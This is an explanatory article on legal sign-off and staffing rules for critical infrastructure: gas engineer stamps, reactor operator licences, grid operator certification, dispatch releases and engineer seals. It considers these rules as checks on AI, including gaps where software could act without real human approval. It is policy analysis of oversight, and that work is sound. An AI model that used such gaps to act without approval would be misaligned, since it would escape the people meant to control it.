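# Laws requiring a certified human to approve decisions in critical infrastructure, as a safeguard against autonomous AI

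## What is a human sign-off requirement?

A human sign-off requirement is a legal rule that a decision may not take effect until a qualified person approves it. Such rules already govern some decisions about nuclear reactors, power grids, flights and engineered works like bridges and dams. Legislators now propose similar rules for AI in critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water and transport whose failure would seriously harm public health, safety or the economy. A certified person is someone whom a public or recognised body has examined and authorised for a task. No general statute in force appears to require a certified person to approve each action an AI system takes in critical infrastructure. The existing requirements come from older laws for licensing human engineers and operators.

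If an AI system at a Massachusetts gas company forecast a hard winter and proposed raising the maximum pressure in part of the network, state law would require a licensed professional engineer to approve the plan before work began. The example is hypothetical, but AI has already controlled pressure in a real gas network. SGN's *Smart gas grid trial delivers significant cut in methane emissions* (2025) describes a six-month trial in southern England in which an AI platform automatically adjusted network pressure as demand and weather changed. It cut average pressure at the governors, the devices that regulate pressure, by up to 31%. Engineers still set most British governors by hand, many of them four times a year, according to a project summary from the Energy Networks Association. World Pipelines' *Utonomy successfully installs medium pressure solution at Delgaz Grid* reports that a Romanian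 gas network installed the same supplier's remote controls in May 2026, with the machine-learning scheduler to follow.

Massachusetts passed its law in response to a gas disaster. The federal accident report, the NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), describes what happened. On 13 September 2018, a crew replacing pipe for Columbia Gas took an old cast-iron main out of service. Half a mile away, two pressure regulators still measured the pressure in that main through small pipes called sensing lines. As the pressure fell, the regulators opened fully, as designed, and let gas at about 75 pounds per square inch into a network meant to run at about half a pound. One person died, 22 went to hospital, and fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings. At the time Massachusetts, like many other states, exempted utilities from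 the rule that a licensed engineer must stamp plans affecting public safety. By the end of the year, the state had ended the exemption for risky gas work.

### Six parts of the rule

Anyone drafting a sign-off requirement must specify which decisions it covers, who may approve them, what act counts as approval, what the approver must know, when they must give approval, and what happens if approval is missing.

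The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 148* applies to plans for gas work that "could pose a material risk to public safety", and lets the state's utility regulator determine which work that is. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Guidelines for Use of Professional Engineers for Gas Utility Work* (2021) list fourteen kinds of "complex project". One is an adjustment at a regulator station that raises or lowers the system's maximum pressure, so the proposal in the example needs an engineer. The rule does not require an engineer for much of what a pressure-control system does, such as using software to raise and lower the pressure throughout the day without changing the maximum.

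The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Use of Professional Engineers for Gas Utility Work*, the regulation under the statute, requires the approver to be a professional engineer registered in the state who also has "Sufficient Knowledge". This means understanding gas facilities in general and the company's own pipelines and procedures. The licence alone requires a four-year degree, two examinations and four years of supervised experience.

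Other proposals differ on who may approve the work. An amendment before the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) would have required a licensed engineer's approval before construction on any gas distribution project. The engineering firm RK&K's *Upcoming Industry Changes for PE Approvals on Public Utility Projects* (2019) quotes a competing text that would also have accepted a "subject matter expert or other employee" with the necessary knowledge, which comes close to letting the company choose. Companies already have that role for pipeline workers, because the U.S. Code's *Verification of pipeline qualification programs* requires the "operator" (the company, not the person at the controls) to run the programme that qualifies its own staff. The members of the 2018 crew, who followed incorrect instructions, had all qualified under the federal rules, and the NTSB ruled out their training as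 a factor.

The engineer must stamp the final drawings, specifications and procedures. A stamp on a draft marked "preliminary" does not satisfy the rule. The stamped documents must also belong to a site-specific package, which leaves little room for a standing approval, meaning one given in advance for a whole class of later actions. For example, an engineer would be unlikely to satisfy the rule by stamping a sheet that permits whatever maximum the software chooses next year. The Department's guidelines also require the engineer to produce the documents or directly supervise their production. An engineer who only read a plan that an AI system drafted alone would probably not meet this requirement.

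The hardest part of a sign-off requirement to write down is what the approver must know. The Massachusetts engineer has to ensure that the plans meet the safety rules and that the construction steps are in an adequate order, which requires decent records. In 2018 the sensing lines appeared neither in the company's digital map nor in the drawings available to the field engineer, so even a careful reader of the work package could have found nothing wrong. An AI system adds a second gap, in what the approver knows about how the system works. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, said that most utilities could not reconstruct what such a system read, what it did and why. For the gas main, the engineer would want to know at least which sensors the forecast relied on and whether they were still on live pipe. The federal pipeline regulator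 addressed this more directly for control rooms. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2009) requires companies to give controllers the information they need for their duties.

The stamp must come before work starts, except in an emergency. The regulation defines an emergency as a clear and imminent danger that demands immediate action, and it expressly excludes lost business or profits. Once the company has restored service, any further complex work needs a stamp again. A company can also apply in writing for an exception from all or part of the rule if it shows why safety would not suffer.

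A company faces a fine if the stamp is missing. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 105A* sets civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, counts each day as a separate violation, and caps the total for a related series at $10 million. It doubles those limits for a company that did something similar in the previous three years. A Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities regulation applies these penalties to a series of gas safety codes, including the engineer rule. The penalties apply only after a violation, and neither the statute nor the engineer regulation requires a technical lock that would prevent changes to a pressure regulator until the stamp exists. If an AI system has a control channel to the pressure regulator, the law forbids an unapproved change but does not physically prevent it.

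### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before the system can take it, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system act by itself and can intervene. Suppose the AI system chooses a new pressure setting while the engineer is away. With a human in the loop, the pressure stays the same until the engineer approves the change. With a human on the loop, the system might announce that it will make the change in ten minutes unless someone objects, so the pressure could change before the engineer sees the announcement.

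In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. A person in the loop is "constitutive", meaning the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person on the loop is "corrective", meaning the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. They argue that the roles differ in kind, and object to an influential older scale of automation that puts "acts if the human approves" and "acts unless the human vetoes" on neighbouring steps, as if the second were only slightly more automatic.

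Under their test, a mandatory sign-off puts the approver in the loop, even when approval has become routine, if the decision cannot in practice take effect without it. This condition matters in Massachusetts, because if the software can reach the regulator directly, the engineer is in the loop only while the company obeys the law.

Whether a human is in the loop also depends on the decision. An engineer who signs off on a new maximum pressure is in the loop for that decision. When software then adjusts the pressure hourly below that maximum, the engineer has at most what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control, meaning that the engineer set the limits beforehand but does not watch individual adjustments and cannot stop them. Baum and Laux count this as being on the loop only if the person can review the system's behavior and revise the limits. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience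 Meets Autonomy*, treat limit-setting as a separate mode, "human-in-command", and expect infrastructure to need several modes at once. They would leave millisecond load balancing on a power grid fully automatic, because people are too slow, and require prior approval for high-consequence steps such as restoring or reconfiguring service.

In public debate, "human in the loop" often covers all of these. *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?* (Saxton, 2026) counts at least four arrangements that go by the name, including one in which nobody could intervene in time. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this use of the phrase to greenwashing, because it reassures people without telling them what the human does. Requiring a company to answer the six questions above about its own system would make it harder to use the phrase this way.

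### Approval and oversight

A law can require human approval without securing effective oversight. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and able to intervene, so as to substantially reduce its risks. A person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without exercising judgment, is in the loop but is only rubber-stamping the system's decisions.

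The Merrimack Valley project came close to having a human sign-off requirement. Columbia Gas required its engineering and construction departments to approve the plans. One construction leader signed all three reviews without objecting that the plans left out moving the sensing lines, although he had e-mailed another department about the need to move them. The third review is recorded only by signatures on the second review's form. Two holders of engineering licences also had to review and sign off on the project. The NTSB nevertheless judged that a review by every department, together with a professional engineer's seal, would likely have caught the omission. It may be right, since a seal makes the engineer personally accountable and requires control over the work, which neither licence-holder had. But the judgment concerns a review that never took place, and it combines the seal with a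 wider review that would have included the department responsible for the pressure regulators, so it is unclear how much the seal alone would have helped.

Oversight can also exist without approval. A controller who watches the pressure and can close a valve provides oversight, even though no change waits for the controller's consent. But the controller must be able to act, and in 2018 the controller at the monitoring centre in Ohio could see the pressures but had no remote control over them. The centre recorded the pressure rise at 3:57 p.m. and received its first alarm at 4:04. The controller telephoned a technician at 4:06, but nobody at the faulty station recognised the problem and began to shut the regulators down until 4:30.

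One person can hold both roles, and sometimes nobody else is available. Baum and Laux warn that someone who helps run a process becomes less detached from it and more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They suggest adding a second overseer who is less involved in the work, or displays that show where the approver's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. They also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgment without the system. An engineer with separate gauge readings could, but one who knows the network only through the AI system's model of it is a weak check on that model.

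Baum and Laux's taxonomy is partly stipulated. They chose not to survey how others use the words, and in ordinary speech an engineer who scrutinises every plan is surely overseeing something. They would reply that this engineer has two roles. The label itself matters little. The practical consequence is that a record of approvals cannot by itself prove the effective oversight that the EU AI Act requires.

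### Kinds of rule, and licences versus credentials

The legal force of a sign-off rule depends on who made it. A legislature passes a statute, such as Section 148. An agency writes regulations under powers granted by statute. The Massachusetts regulation specifies who qualifies and requires companies to keep the stamped documents for the useful life of the pipe and at least five years after it is abandoned.

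Industry bodies write standards, which become mandatory when a regulator includes them in a rule. For example, PHMSA's *Control Room Management Remaining Items of Concern* describes a requirement that pipeline companies implement a section of an American Petroleum Institute (API) standard to coordinate changes with control-room staff. Otherwise a standard is voluntary, as API's recommended practice on pipeline safety management was in 2018. After the accident, the state ordered Columbia Gas to adopt that practice, which made it binding on that one company. The regulation overrides the Massachusetts "guidelines" in any conflict, but a gas company would still be unwise to treat them as advice, because they use "must" throughout and carry out a task that the statute assigns to the Department.

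A licence also differs from a credential, though people often use the words interchangeably (the NTSB calls the engineer's licence "a valued credential"). A licence is permission to practise, which a public body grants to a person it has examined. A credential, in the narrower sense used here, is whatever shows that an approval came from the approver, such as a seal, password, access card or signing key. Unlike a licence, a credential can pass to someone or something else. An engineer may leave a seal in an unlocked drawer, and software can hold a password even though it could never qualify for a licence.

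### Three purposes

Sign-off laws may aim to catch errors, to make someone responsible, or to keep machines from acting alone. A rule can serve one of these aims and fail another. If an engineer approves an AI system's pressure plan without reading it, the approval catches no errors, but the engineer is still responsible for the plan and the system still had to wait for a human.

The aims can even conflict. After the accident, Columbia's parent company began fitting automatic pressure-control equipment to all its low-pressure networks. This equipment guards against errors because it acts without human approval, so requiring sign-off first would leave customers less safe.

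Sign-off requirements can also misplace responsibility. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then escape accountability for the harm. A gas company could use a named engineer in the same way, although the Massachusetts penalties make that harder because they apply to the company itself. The Massachusetts rule is weakest as a safeguard against machines acting alone, because it reserves only the decision about maximum pressure for an engineer and leaves pressures below it to whoever or whatever runs the network.

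## Which control-room decisions are reserved for licensed operators?

American reactor rules also cover the daily running of the plant, which the Massachusetts gas rule does not. While a conventional reactor is operating, its owner may let only licensed operators work the controls, and at least one of them must be present at the controls at all times. On the electricity grid, a mandatory standard requires companies to put certified people at the desks from which they run the high-voltage system. Neither set of rules requires a signature on each decision. Both sets of rules were written for human staff, and their wording is hard to apply to software.

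### The reactor rules, clause by clause

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines an operator as "any individual who manipulates the controls" of a nuclear facility. The Act uses "person" for a wider category that includes companies and government agencies, so an "individual" is a human being. It directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to license individuals as operators and decide what qualifications they need. Under this wording, a human who works the controls needs a licence, but the Act does not require that a human work them. That requirement comes from NRC regulations, which the agency can change without a new statute. Its newer reactor rules, Parts 53 and 57, take a different approach.

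For conventional reactors, the main source is the NRC's *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses*, which lists terms that form part of every power reactor's operating licence. In its 2009 text, paragraph (i) forbids the plant owner ("the licensee") to let "anyone who is not a licensed operator or senior operator" manipulate the controls. If the owner breaks this condition, the NRC can suspend, modify or revoke the plant's licence.

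eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, the NRC's operator-licensing regulation as it stood in July 2026, defines controls as "apparatus and mechanisms the manipulation of which directly affects the reactivity or power level", so not everything in a control room counts as one. Reactivity measures whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. The drives that move the neutron-absorbing control rods clearly qualify. A pump that feeds water to the plant can also change the reactor's power, but only indirectly, by changing the temperature of the cooling water.

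Paragraph (j) covers equipment of this indirect kind. An unlicensed worker may use it, but "only with the knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator who is at the controls. This is the closest the everyday rules come to a sign-off requirement, although a spoken yes would satisfy it. The paragraph does not define consent. Plants have long used automatic feedwater control, which makes small corrections all day without an operator agreeing to each one. Consent must therefore include a standing approval, given when the operator switches the equipment to automatic. The same kind of consent could presumably cover an AI system running a feedwater pump. It is less clear that the operator would have the required "knowledge" if nobody in the room could predict what the system would do next.

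Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator at the controls at all times while the facility operates. Paragraph (l) requires the plant owner to name senior operators, who hold a higher licence, to direct the others. Paragraph (m) sets staffing levels. A senior operator must be in the control room, in addition to the operator at the controls, whenever the reactor is in any state other than cold shutdown or refuelling. During any change to the core, such as loading fuel, a senior operator must supervise directly and may have no other duties at the time. The ban on other duties is unusual among these clauses because it protects the supervisor's attention and not only their presence.

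Paragraphs (x) and (y) contain a true sign-off requirement. In an emergency, paragraph (x) lets the plant owner depart from a licence condition or from the plant's technical specifications, which are its binding operating limits. The action must be immediately needed to protect the public, and no permitted action that would protect people as well may be immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure before anyone carries it out. (At a plant that has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler may approve instead.)

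Massachusetts, by contrast, suspends the requirement for an engineer's stamp in emergencies. The rules probably differ because a gas engineer may be hours away when a main ruptures, while paragraph (m) already requires a senior operator in the reactor's control room, who can be asked for approval in seconds. A legislator who wanted human approval of an AI system's emergency actions would likewise have to pay for a qualified person on shift around the clock.

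### Why automatic shutdown does not break the rule

Every American power reactor has a protection system that inserts the control rods without anyone's approval when instruments detect a dangerous condition. The NRC's general design criteria, in an appendix to the same Part 50, require this system to start automatically. This is consistent with paragraph (i), even though the rods are controls, because that paragraph restricts whom the plant owner may allow to manipulate the controls, and no person manipulates them when the protection system trips the reactor.

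If "anyone" in paragraph (i) means any human being, the paragraph does not forbid a plant owner from connecting an AI system to the rod drives and letting it adjust the reactor's power through the day. The AI system is no more "anyone" than the protection system is, and the paragraph does not distinguish between automation that shuts a reactor down and automation that raises its power. The drafters may not have wanted this result. Many pressurised-water reactors already have an automatic mode in which a simple controller moves rods to hold the coolant at the right temperature.

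A reasonable counterargument is that the paragraph is meant to let only people examined by the NRC change a reactor's power, and a company could defeat that purpose by putting software between an unlicensed employee and the rods. An engineer who sets a power target from an office and leaves an AI system to reach it is arguably manipulating the controls through the system, much as someone who pushed a lever with a pole would be. This argument is strongest when a person has chosen the particular change, and weaker when the system decides what the power should be, which is the case that worries people most.

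Paragraph (n) of the licence is a firmer obstacle for the plant owner. It forbids unauthorised alterations to the facility that would change its technical specifications. Giving an AI system access to the control rods would raise questions about the plant's design, which the NRC reviews, long before it raised questions about who is an operator. But in a design review the NRC judges whether equipment is safe enough, and it can approve the equipment without requiring that a human make the decisions.

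Only a written interpretation by the NRC's General Counsel binds the agency on what Part 55 means, unless the Commission specifically authorises another in writing. This provision expires on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends it.

### What an operator's licence proves

Each licence is for one person at a particular plant. Before applying, a trainee must carry out at least five significant manipulations that change reactivity or power, on the plant itself or on a simulator that models it. Part 55 lets trainees do this without a licence while a licensed operator is present and directing them. The plant owner must also certify that it needs the operator, so nobody can get a licence before a plant needs them.

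The applicant then takes a written examination and an operating test, which combines a walk through the plant with simulator exercises in interpreting alarms, handling faults and working as part of a crew. Senior operators must also show that they can direct others. Plant owners may write, supervise and grade the written examination and may draft the operating test, but the NRC must approve both beforehand. An applicant must wait two months to reapply after a first failure, six months after a second, and two years after each later one.

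A physician must examine each applicant, and each licensed operator every two years. The NRC can attach conditions to a licence to accommodate a medical problem. Operators must also pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification cycle, which lasts at most two years. To keep a licence active, an operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. The licence expires after six years.

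An AI system could not become a licensed operator, though it might do well on the written exam and perhaps on the simulator test. Part 55 defines an operator as an individual and requires a medical examination by a physician, which software cannot undergo. A company that wants software to run a reactor therefore has to argue that the task doesn't require an operator.

The licence is good evidence that a person can run a given reactor by hand, but weaker evidence that they can judge an AI system's proposals. The examination covers reactor physics, plant systems and procedures, but not when to distrust a recommendation from a learning system. An operator who moves a rod because an AI system recommended it complies fully with paragraph (i), even without thinking about the recommendation, because the rule reserves the act for a licensed person and does not specify where the decision must come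 from.

### Who staffs the grid's control desks

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid that serves nearly 400 million people in the United States and Canada. In the United States they take effect once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The standard on staff qualifications, PER-003-2, dates in its current form from 2018. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* applies it to three kinds of organisation: reliability coordinators, which watch over a wide area; transmission operators, which run the lines; and balancing authorities, which keep generation matched to demand. (A "transmission operator" in this sense is a company.)

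Each organisation must staff its "Real-time operating positions" with system operators who hold a valid NERC certificate. These are the positions that perform "reliability-related tasks", a phrase the standard does not define. The required certificate depends on the job. Operators at a reliability coordinator must show competence in eight areas, including voltage control and emergency operations, while those at a balancing authority need only four.

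A footnote allows people without NERC certification to perform a reliability-related task if a certified system operator stationed at the same position directly supervises them. That operator "has ultimate responsibility for the performance of the reliability-related tasks". The obvious use is training. For example, a trainee can switch a line out of service while a certified colleague sits alongside.

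To show compliance, a company needs a list of its real-time positions, a list of the operators assigned to them, the operators' certificates, and work schedules or logs showing who was on duty. It keeps these records for three years or back to its last audit, whichever is longer. An auditor could find a company fully compliant without examining any operator's decisions. The records also would not show whose account issued a given command, which matters where operators share accounts. The standard has only one grade of violation, "severe", which applies when a company fails to put a certified operator in a position that needs one.

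### Does the footnote cover software?

"Personnel" ordinarily means people, and NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual. Software therefore cannot hold the certificate, and calling it uncertified personnel stretches the word's meaning. If a regulator accepted that reading anyway, a certified operator would have to sit at the position, directly supervise whatever the software did, and carry ultimate responsibility for it. The operator would not have to approve the software's actions in advance, because the footnote requires supervision but not prior approval.

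Treating the software as the operator's tool is more natural. Balancing authorities already use automatic generation control, which sends new output targets to power stations every few seconds, and nobody thinks this breaks the standard or makes the control program a trainee. On this view, an AI system could do far more of the work at a desk, and the company would comply as long as a certified person occupied the desk. The footnote, including its sentence about ultimate responsibility, would not apply, though the operator might still be answerable under the company's own rules or other standards.

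The hardest case is one in which software takes over every task at a position and the company sends the operator home. The company would seem to have failed to staff the position, but it could reply that the position no longer exists, because the standard requires it to list its own real-time operating positions and does not fix their number. A regulator could fairly insist that somebody must be responsible for control, since the standard's stated purpose refers to positions "responsible for control of the Bulk Electric System". That seems the better reading of what the drafters meant, but it relies on the standard's purpose to fill a gap in its requirements, and a company with good lawyers could contest it.

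Even the strict reading would be hard to apply to software that acts quickly. Direct supervision makes sense for a trainee who performs a few switching operations an hour. A person beside a system that takes hundreds of small actions a minute can watch the overall result, but cannot supervise the actions in the way the footnote was probably meant to require. The operator would still have ultimate responsibility. Adapting the footnote for AI would require additions such as a limit on how fast the software may act or a list of actions that must wait for the operator's approval.

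### What NERC has said about AI

NERC has published advice and plans on AI in control rooms but no binding rule. In November 2024 it issued a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations. AI was a minor topic in NERC's *2025 ERO Reliability Risk Priorities Report* (2025). The committee behind the report surveyed the industry over the winter of 2024–25, and some respondents added "governance issues for AI" to the committee's list of risks. The committee did not select it as one of the five risks to discuss in full.

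By August 2026, AI had become a higher priority for NERC. The draft of its *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) names AI tools, cloud technology and very large computing loads as a focus of most of its work over the next three years. The draft does not specify which AI tools or whether they would be used in control rooms. It lists nine projects that NERC expects to finish drafting before it moves to a new procedure for writing standards. One covers cloud services and another covers the effect of computing loads on the grid, but none covers AI in real-time operations.

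A new standard would also take time. NERC expects its new procedure for developing standards to be fully in place only in the third or fourth quarter of 2027. Under the current procedure, companies and other interested parties vote on each draft. Completed projects averaged two ballots, but those now in development tend to need at least three. NERC has also postponed its once-a-decade reviews of existing standards until it finishes changing the process. Grid companies will probably be putting AI systems into control rooms under the 2018 wording for some time.

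One of NERC's six regional bodies has been more direct about the role of people. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk for the Texas regional entity, Dziho (2026) told grid companies that AI is "not a replacement for engineers or operators" and advised them to have people review AI recommendations and to fit AI into the existing NERC framework. In the talk's diagram of real-time use, an operator reviews the model's prediction before anyone makes a decision. The talk is guidance from a data specialist on the regional body's staff and does not interpret PER-003-2.

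The talk also included a small demonstration of what such a review would involve. Dziho trained a model to predict which points on a test network were at risk of abnormal voltage. It was right for 38 of 45 points. It raised two false alarms, which an operator reviewing the results could catch, but it also classed five of the 21 at-risk points as normal. An operator who checked only the warnings would have missed those five. The model was a teaching example built on a single snapshot of an artificial network, so its error rate is weak evidence about commercial systems. Missed warnings are a general problem, though, and a rule that requires operators to review recommendations doesn't cover those the system fails to make.

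### Controlling the controls or staffing the desk

The reactor rules restrict who may operate the controls, while the grid standard only requires certified operators to be on duty. For example, an AI system at a grid control centre might conclude that a nuclear plant should cut its output by a tenth because a transmission line is close to overloading. PER-003-2 would let the software send that request by itself, provided a certified operator was on duty. At the reactor, a licensed operator would have to make the change, and could refuse, unless the plant already had an approved automatic system for the purpose. In Baum and Laux's terms, the reactor operator's role is constitutive, while the grid operator's is at most corrective.

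A rule about the controls gives stronger protection, but it depends on defining what counts as a control. The NRC could write a definition because only a limited number of mechanisms directly change a reactor's power. A grid has thousands of switches, generators and settings, and almost any of them can matter in an emergency. If only a certified person could operate each one, the automatic systems that hold the grid's frequency steady would be unlawful. A staffing rule avoids this problem and does not need rewriting whenever the equipment changes, but it can still be met while software takes over nearly all of the work.

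Both designs depend on qualified people paying attention while they are present. In 1987 the NRC found a plant where they weren't paying attention.

### Peach Bottom

In March 1987 the NRC received reports that control-room operators had been seen sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania then run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. On 31 March it ordered the company to shut down the reactor that was running and to keep the other, already stopped for refuelling, out of service. According to the order, control-room staff, including licensed operators, senior operators and shift supervisors, had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly on the shift from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. The NRC also concluded that the company knew or should have known about this.

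The people in the room had passed the examinations and held the right licences. The numbers on the shift roster could have matched the staffing table in paragraph (m) on every night in question. Having several licensed people present did not help, since the supervisors responsible for keeping the others alert were among those at fault. The NRC learned of the problem because somebody reported it. PER-003-2 would miss the same problem, because a certificate and a work schedule look the same whether or not the operator was awake.

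No accident followed. The reactor's automatic protection system was still in service, and for parts of those nights it may have been a more dependable safeguard than the crew. This is limited evidence against the idea that human presence is what keeps a plant safe from its machines, because no emergency tested the crew's response and automatic protection covers only the conditions its designers foresaw. The NRC did not accept automatic protection as a substitute for an alert crew.

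It is not clear that a sign-off requirement would have worked better. Any action that needed approval would have waited, because a sleeping operator cannot approve anything. But a reactor at steady power needs few decisions, so on a quiet night there might have been nothing to approve and no sign that the approver was asleep. A plant owner could require operators to press a button at intervals, as some railways do with drivers. That would show that somebody was awake enough to press it, but not that they were watching the reactor.

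The presence rule did give the NRC people to hold to account. The plant stayed shut for about two years, and in 1988 the agency proposed fining the company $1.25 million and also fining individual operators. If software alone had been running the reactor, the NRC could still have fined the company, but there would have been no licensed operators to penalise.

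## How do laws make one engineer or flight dispatcher answer for a decision?

The reactor and grid rules require qualified people to be present, but mostly don't specify which of them answers for a given decision. Two older American rules make a named person answer for each decision. Before a scheduled airline flight leaves, the captain and a dispatcher must both sign its release. Before work starts on a bridge, a dam or a large building, a licensed engineer normally has to seal the plans.

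### The dispatch release

A flight dispatcher plans flights and follows their progress from the ground. The signing rule, eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, covers "domestic and flag operations", broadly an airline's scheduled flights within the United States and abroad. For each flight, the airline must prepare a release based on information from an authorised dispatcher. The captain and the dispatcher may sign it "only if they both believe that the flight can be made with safety".

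Suppose a dispatcher plans a flight from Chicago to Denver and thinks the afternoon storms will leave enough room to land, but the captain reads the same forecast and wants more fuel. The flight cannot leave until they agree. The word "both" in the rule makes this stricter than two separate approvals, because a captain who is happy with the plan is not allowed to sign if they know the dispatcher has doubts.

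A rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) makes the pilot in command and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. The FAA, the federal aviation regulator, adds in its guidance that an airline must not let its business objectives override their safety concerns.

The dispatcher may delegate the authority to sign a release for a particular flight, but not the authority to dispatch. A dispatcher who has finished planning the Denver flight can therefore ask a colleague to sign the release, but the decision to let the flight go remains the dispatcher's. The rule does not list to whom the dispatcher may delegate signing, so an airline could perhaps argue that software may sign once the dispatcher has decided, though it could not let the software make the decision. The words "a particular flight" also seem to exclude a standing instruction to sign every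 release that the planning software produces.

The rule's weakness is that it does not specify how the dispatcher must come to believe the flight is safe. A dispatcher who trusts the planning software because it has been right for years can sign honestly while adding little to what the software already did. Signing without thinking at all breaks the rule, because the dispatcher has formed no belief, but an inspector would struggle to prove it.

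### The engineer's seal and responsible charge

An engineer who seals a plan must have been in responsible charge of it, which means having personally directed and controlled the work. State boards license engineers in the United States, so the details vary by state. The boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which publishes the *Model Law* (2023) as a template for states to adopt.

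Nebraska has one of the fuller definitions of direct supervision. Under the Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work*, the engineer must have and use the authority to change, reject or approve both the unfinished work and the final product. The engineer must examine and direct the project continuously "throughout the development of the work", so a careful review of the finished plan would not be enough. The engineer must also personally know the project's limitations and special requirements.

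Utah is more flexible. Its statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets an engineer seal a plan that the engineer prepared personally, or that an employee, subordinate, associate or drafter prepared under a licensed engineer's supervision. The engineer may also seal a plan by another licensed engineer or architect after reviewing all of it thoroughly and making any necessary corrections. Utah therefore accepts a review after the fact only when a licensed engineer or architect did the original work.

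In May 2024, North Carolina stopped limiting responsible charge to work by the engineer's own employees, according to NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The leading case on what engineers commit to when they apply their seal arose from a walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City. On 17 July 1981, two walkways hanging above the hotel lobby fell with 1,500 to 2,000 people below, killing 114 and injuring at least 186.

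Missouri's licensing board brought a disciplinary case against two engineers and their firm, G.C.E. International. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, had his seal on the structural drawings, and his employee Daniel Duncan ran the engineering day to day. After a state commission heard 27 days of evidence, the board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

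One walkway hung directly above the other. In the original design, six steel rods ran down from the roof through both walkways and held each one independently. The steel fabricator had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods instead, one to hold the upper walkway and another to hang the lower walkway from the upper one. This doubled the load on the connections between the rods and the upper walkway's beams, because they now had to hold up both walkways. The connections also had no backup, so if one failed, the structure would fall.

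Gillum sealed the drawing of these connections without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had. Even with the original rods, the connections shown did not meet the city's building code. Duncan testified that he had expected the fabricator to design them. But the drawings indicated that the engineers had already designed them, and the fabricator worked on that basis.

The firm had two more chances to find the problem. When the fabricator sent its own detailed drawings for approval, a technician at G.C.E. asked Duncan about the change from one set of rods to two. Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept", and he and Gillum approved the drawings. Duncan later testified that he had made a key strength calculation, but it was not in the firm's records, and the court inferred that he had not done the work needed to show that the new design was sound.

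During construction, part of the atrium roof fell in because of poor workmanship. The owner paid G.C.E. extra to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that it had found the walkways satisfactory.

### Why Gillum could not pass the duty on

Gillum argued that the board could not discipline him for Duncan's failures because Missouri law called the right to practise engineering a "personal right" based on the individual's qualifications. The court held that those qualifications include being willing and able to take on the licence's legal responsibilities. It relied mainly on the wording of the licensing statute, which made an engineer who sealed any document for a project responsible for the whole project. The exception was for engineers who attached a signed and sealed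 statement limiting their responsibility to particular documents, which Gillum had not done.

The statute also let unlicensed employees do engineering work only if a licensed engineer directed and checked it, and it exempted a fabricator's staff from licensing. If Gillum could have handed his responsibility to the fabricator, it would have passed to people the board could not discipline. The court thought it "inconceivable" that the legislature had intended this, and concluded that an engineer has a "non-delegable duty of responsibility" for projects he seals.

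Gillum could delegate the work, and nobody objected to Duncan preparing the drawings, but Gillum could not delegate responsibility for them. A flight dispatcher also remains responsible for the decision, but can delegate only the signing.

The engineers also argued that their profession customarily left connections to the fabricator. The court called evidence of this custom "simply irrelevant", because a custom cannot override a statute. For the same reason, an engineer who sealed a design produced by an AI system without checking it probably could not defend the decision by arguing that everybody in the industry now trusts the software. Neither the software nor the fabricator's staff holds a licence that a board could revoke.

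The board also did not have to show that the engineers' failures had caused the collapse. The court accepted a definition of gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty", and held that the board could discipline the engineers, at the latest, once their design became part of the building with their approval. A board can therefore act on a careless seal before anybody is hurt, but in practice it is likely to find out about the carelessness after a structure has collapsed.

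The case is a limited guide to other laws because Missouri's wording was unusually broad. A state that makes the engineer responsible only for the sealed document might reach a different result. The case also concerned licences, not compensation, though vLex's *Alternate Theories of Liability*, from a Missouri legal guide, describes litigants citing the case to argue that a seal by itself creates civil liability.

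### The gas plan that nobody sealed

Despite its strict rule, Missouri was one of many states that exempted public utilities from the requirement for a licensed engineer. Massachusetts was another, so Columbia Gas could dig up a main there in 2018 using plans without an engineer's seal.

The man who signed the plans had an engineering degree and an engineer-in-training certificate but did not yet have enough experience to take the licensing exam. The NTSB, the federal board that investigated the explosions, noted that in many cases the exemption meant the work did not require an engineer of any kind.

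The two licence-holders who signed off on the project did so as managers. The first, who supervised the field engineers, told investigators that he did not look at every step of every project. The company also required approval from the second, the director of field engineering, because the project cost more than $1 million. He did not carefully review each step either, particularly in routine work, and expected his subordinates to make sure that the plans were safe. Much as at the Hyatt, each signer relied on a check that he assumed somebody else had made.

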